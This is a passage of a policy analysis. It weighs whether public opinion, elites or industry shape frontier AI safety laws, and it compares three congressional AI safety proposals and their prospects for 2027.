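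The evidence fits the part of the argument about elites better. European officials, California's expert group and the Chinese leadership all helped bring about rules without a public campaign forcing them to. But the second premise is hard to test, because almost any law has some influential people behind it. Once the outcome is known, a defender of the premise can always claim that there was an elite consensus behind a law that passed and none behind a bill that failed. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure agreement among experts and officials beforehand.

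Some evidence suggests that broad support helps a law survive. A broad coalition twice stopped Congress from blocking state laws, while Colorado gave up much of its law under pressure. But the main frontier laws are too new to have faced a hostile successor government or a costly enforcement case. Their survival could also depend on who enforces them. When Sargent and colleagues asked Americans whom they would trust most to manage advanced AI, many had no clear preference. Among those who had one, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership, far more than chose the US government or private firms alone. A purely national regulator might therefore find it harder to defend an unpopular decision, such as withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

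The evidence best supports the claim that campaigners need more than a poll majority to make a law strict. California and New York both removed provisions that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, but retained requirements that companies publish documents and report incidents. These cases show that industry opposition can weaken a law despite public support. Neither bill became a major concern for voters, so it is unclear whether more voter attention would have saved the stricter provisions.

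Eight cases are too few to separate the influence of voters, experts, companies and the political calendar, and the cases aren't independent. California's second bill was a response to the failure of its first, New York copied California, and analysts quoted by Hendrix think the federal draft borrowed from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. One governor's decision in 2024 may therefore have shaped half the American examples.

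People also remember these cases because they were dramatic, which makes it easy to choose the ones that suit a theory. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 percent, became law. Most covered narrower matters than frontier safety, but the bills that failed with little notice could change the conclusion. A better test would start with every frontier safety bill introduced in a given year and record each bill's provisions, polling and opponents before anyone knew whether it would pass.

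### What Congress might do in 2027

In September 2026, no AI safety bill in Congress had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

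| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would add | Republican backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Obernolte has not joined the new version |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | None |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government standards, and evaluators inside companies | Maloy |

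All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable when their models harm others through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. At the current pace of AI development, the models that worry Congress today would be long out of date by then.

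These proposals are much stricter than what Congress was discussing in June. Public attention to AI rose over the same months, which fits the claim that more attention leads to stricter rules. But the break-in at Hugging Face, the Democrats' victory and warnings from inside the industry came in the same period and could also explain the change. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says a separate bill, on monitoring AI that improves itself, responds directly to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. In that case at least, insiders seem to have influenced Congress without first winning over voters.

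Companies are also trying to shape the details. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. Six weeks later, Dario Amodei published tougher principles that included a power to block models. When a company says it supports regulation, it would help lawmakers to ask for the text of the rules it proposes.

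The Democratic majorities that arrive in January 2027 can choose which bills get a vote, but they will need Republican support to override a veto or to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 Senate votes to end. Democrats also disagree about licensing and liability. The National Law Review expects investigations first and says comprehensive legislation may have to wait until after the 2028 elections unless there is a major AI incident.

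Sponsors could avoid confronting Trump directly by attaching safety rules to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill. They could also add measures he wants. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted by AP, suggests that Democrats might try to match the White House's March list of AI priorities, which includes protecting children and holding down electricity costs. Testing frontier models for catastrophic risks is not on the list, so Democrats would be offering him popular measures in exchange for one he has resisted.

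Trump's position is not entirely fixed. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write into law how his administration already handles new models. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Since Trump's administration already expects audits, he might sign a law requiring them, especially if he could take credit for it. He might equally argue that the law is unnecessary because companies are already complying.

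How a federal bill treats state laws may decide whether it gets enough Republican votes. Technology companies want a federal law mainly to escape 50 different sets of rules, and the original FRONTIER Act offered them some relief. The revised version would make them obey both federal rules and any stricter state ones. That wins over Democrats and safety groups, who feared that a weak national law would override better state laws, but it gives the industry little reason to ask Republicans for their votes. As a compromise, sponsors could propose that states accept a company's federal audit as meeting their own audit requirements. This would save companies money without making any state lower its standards.
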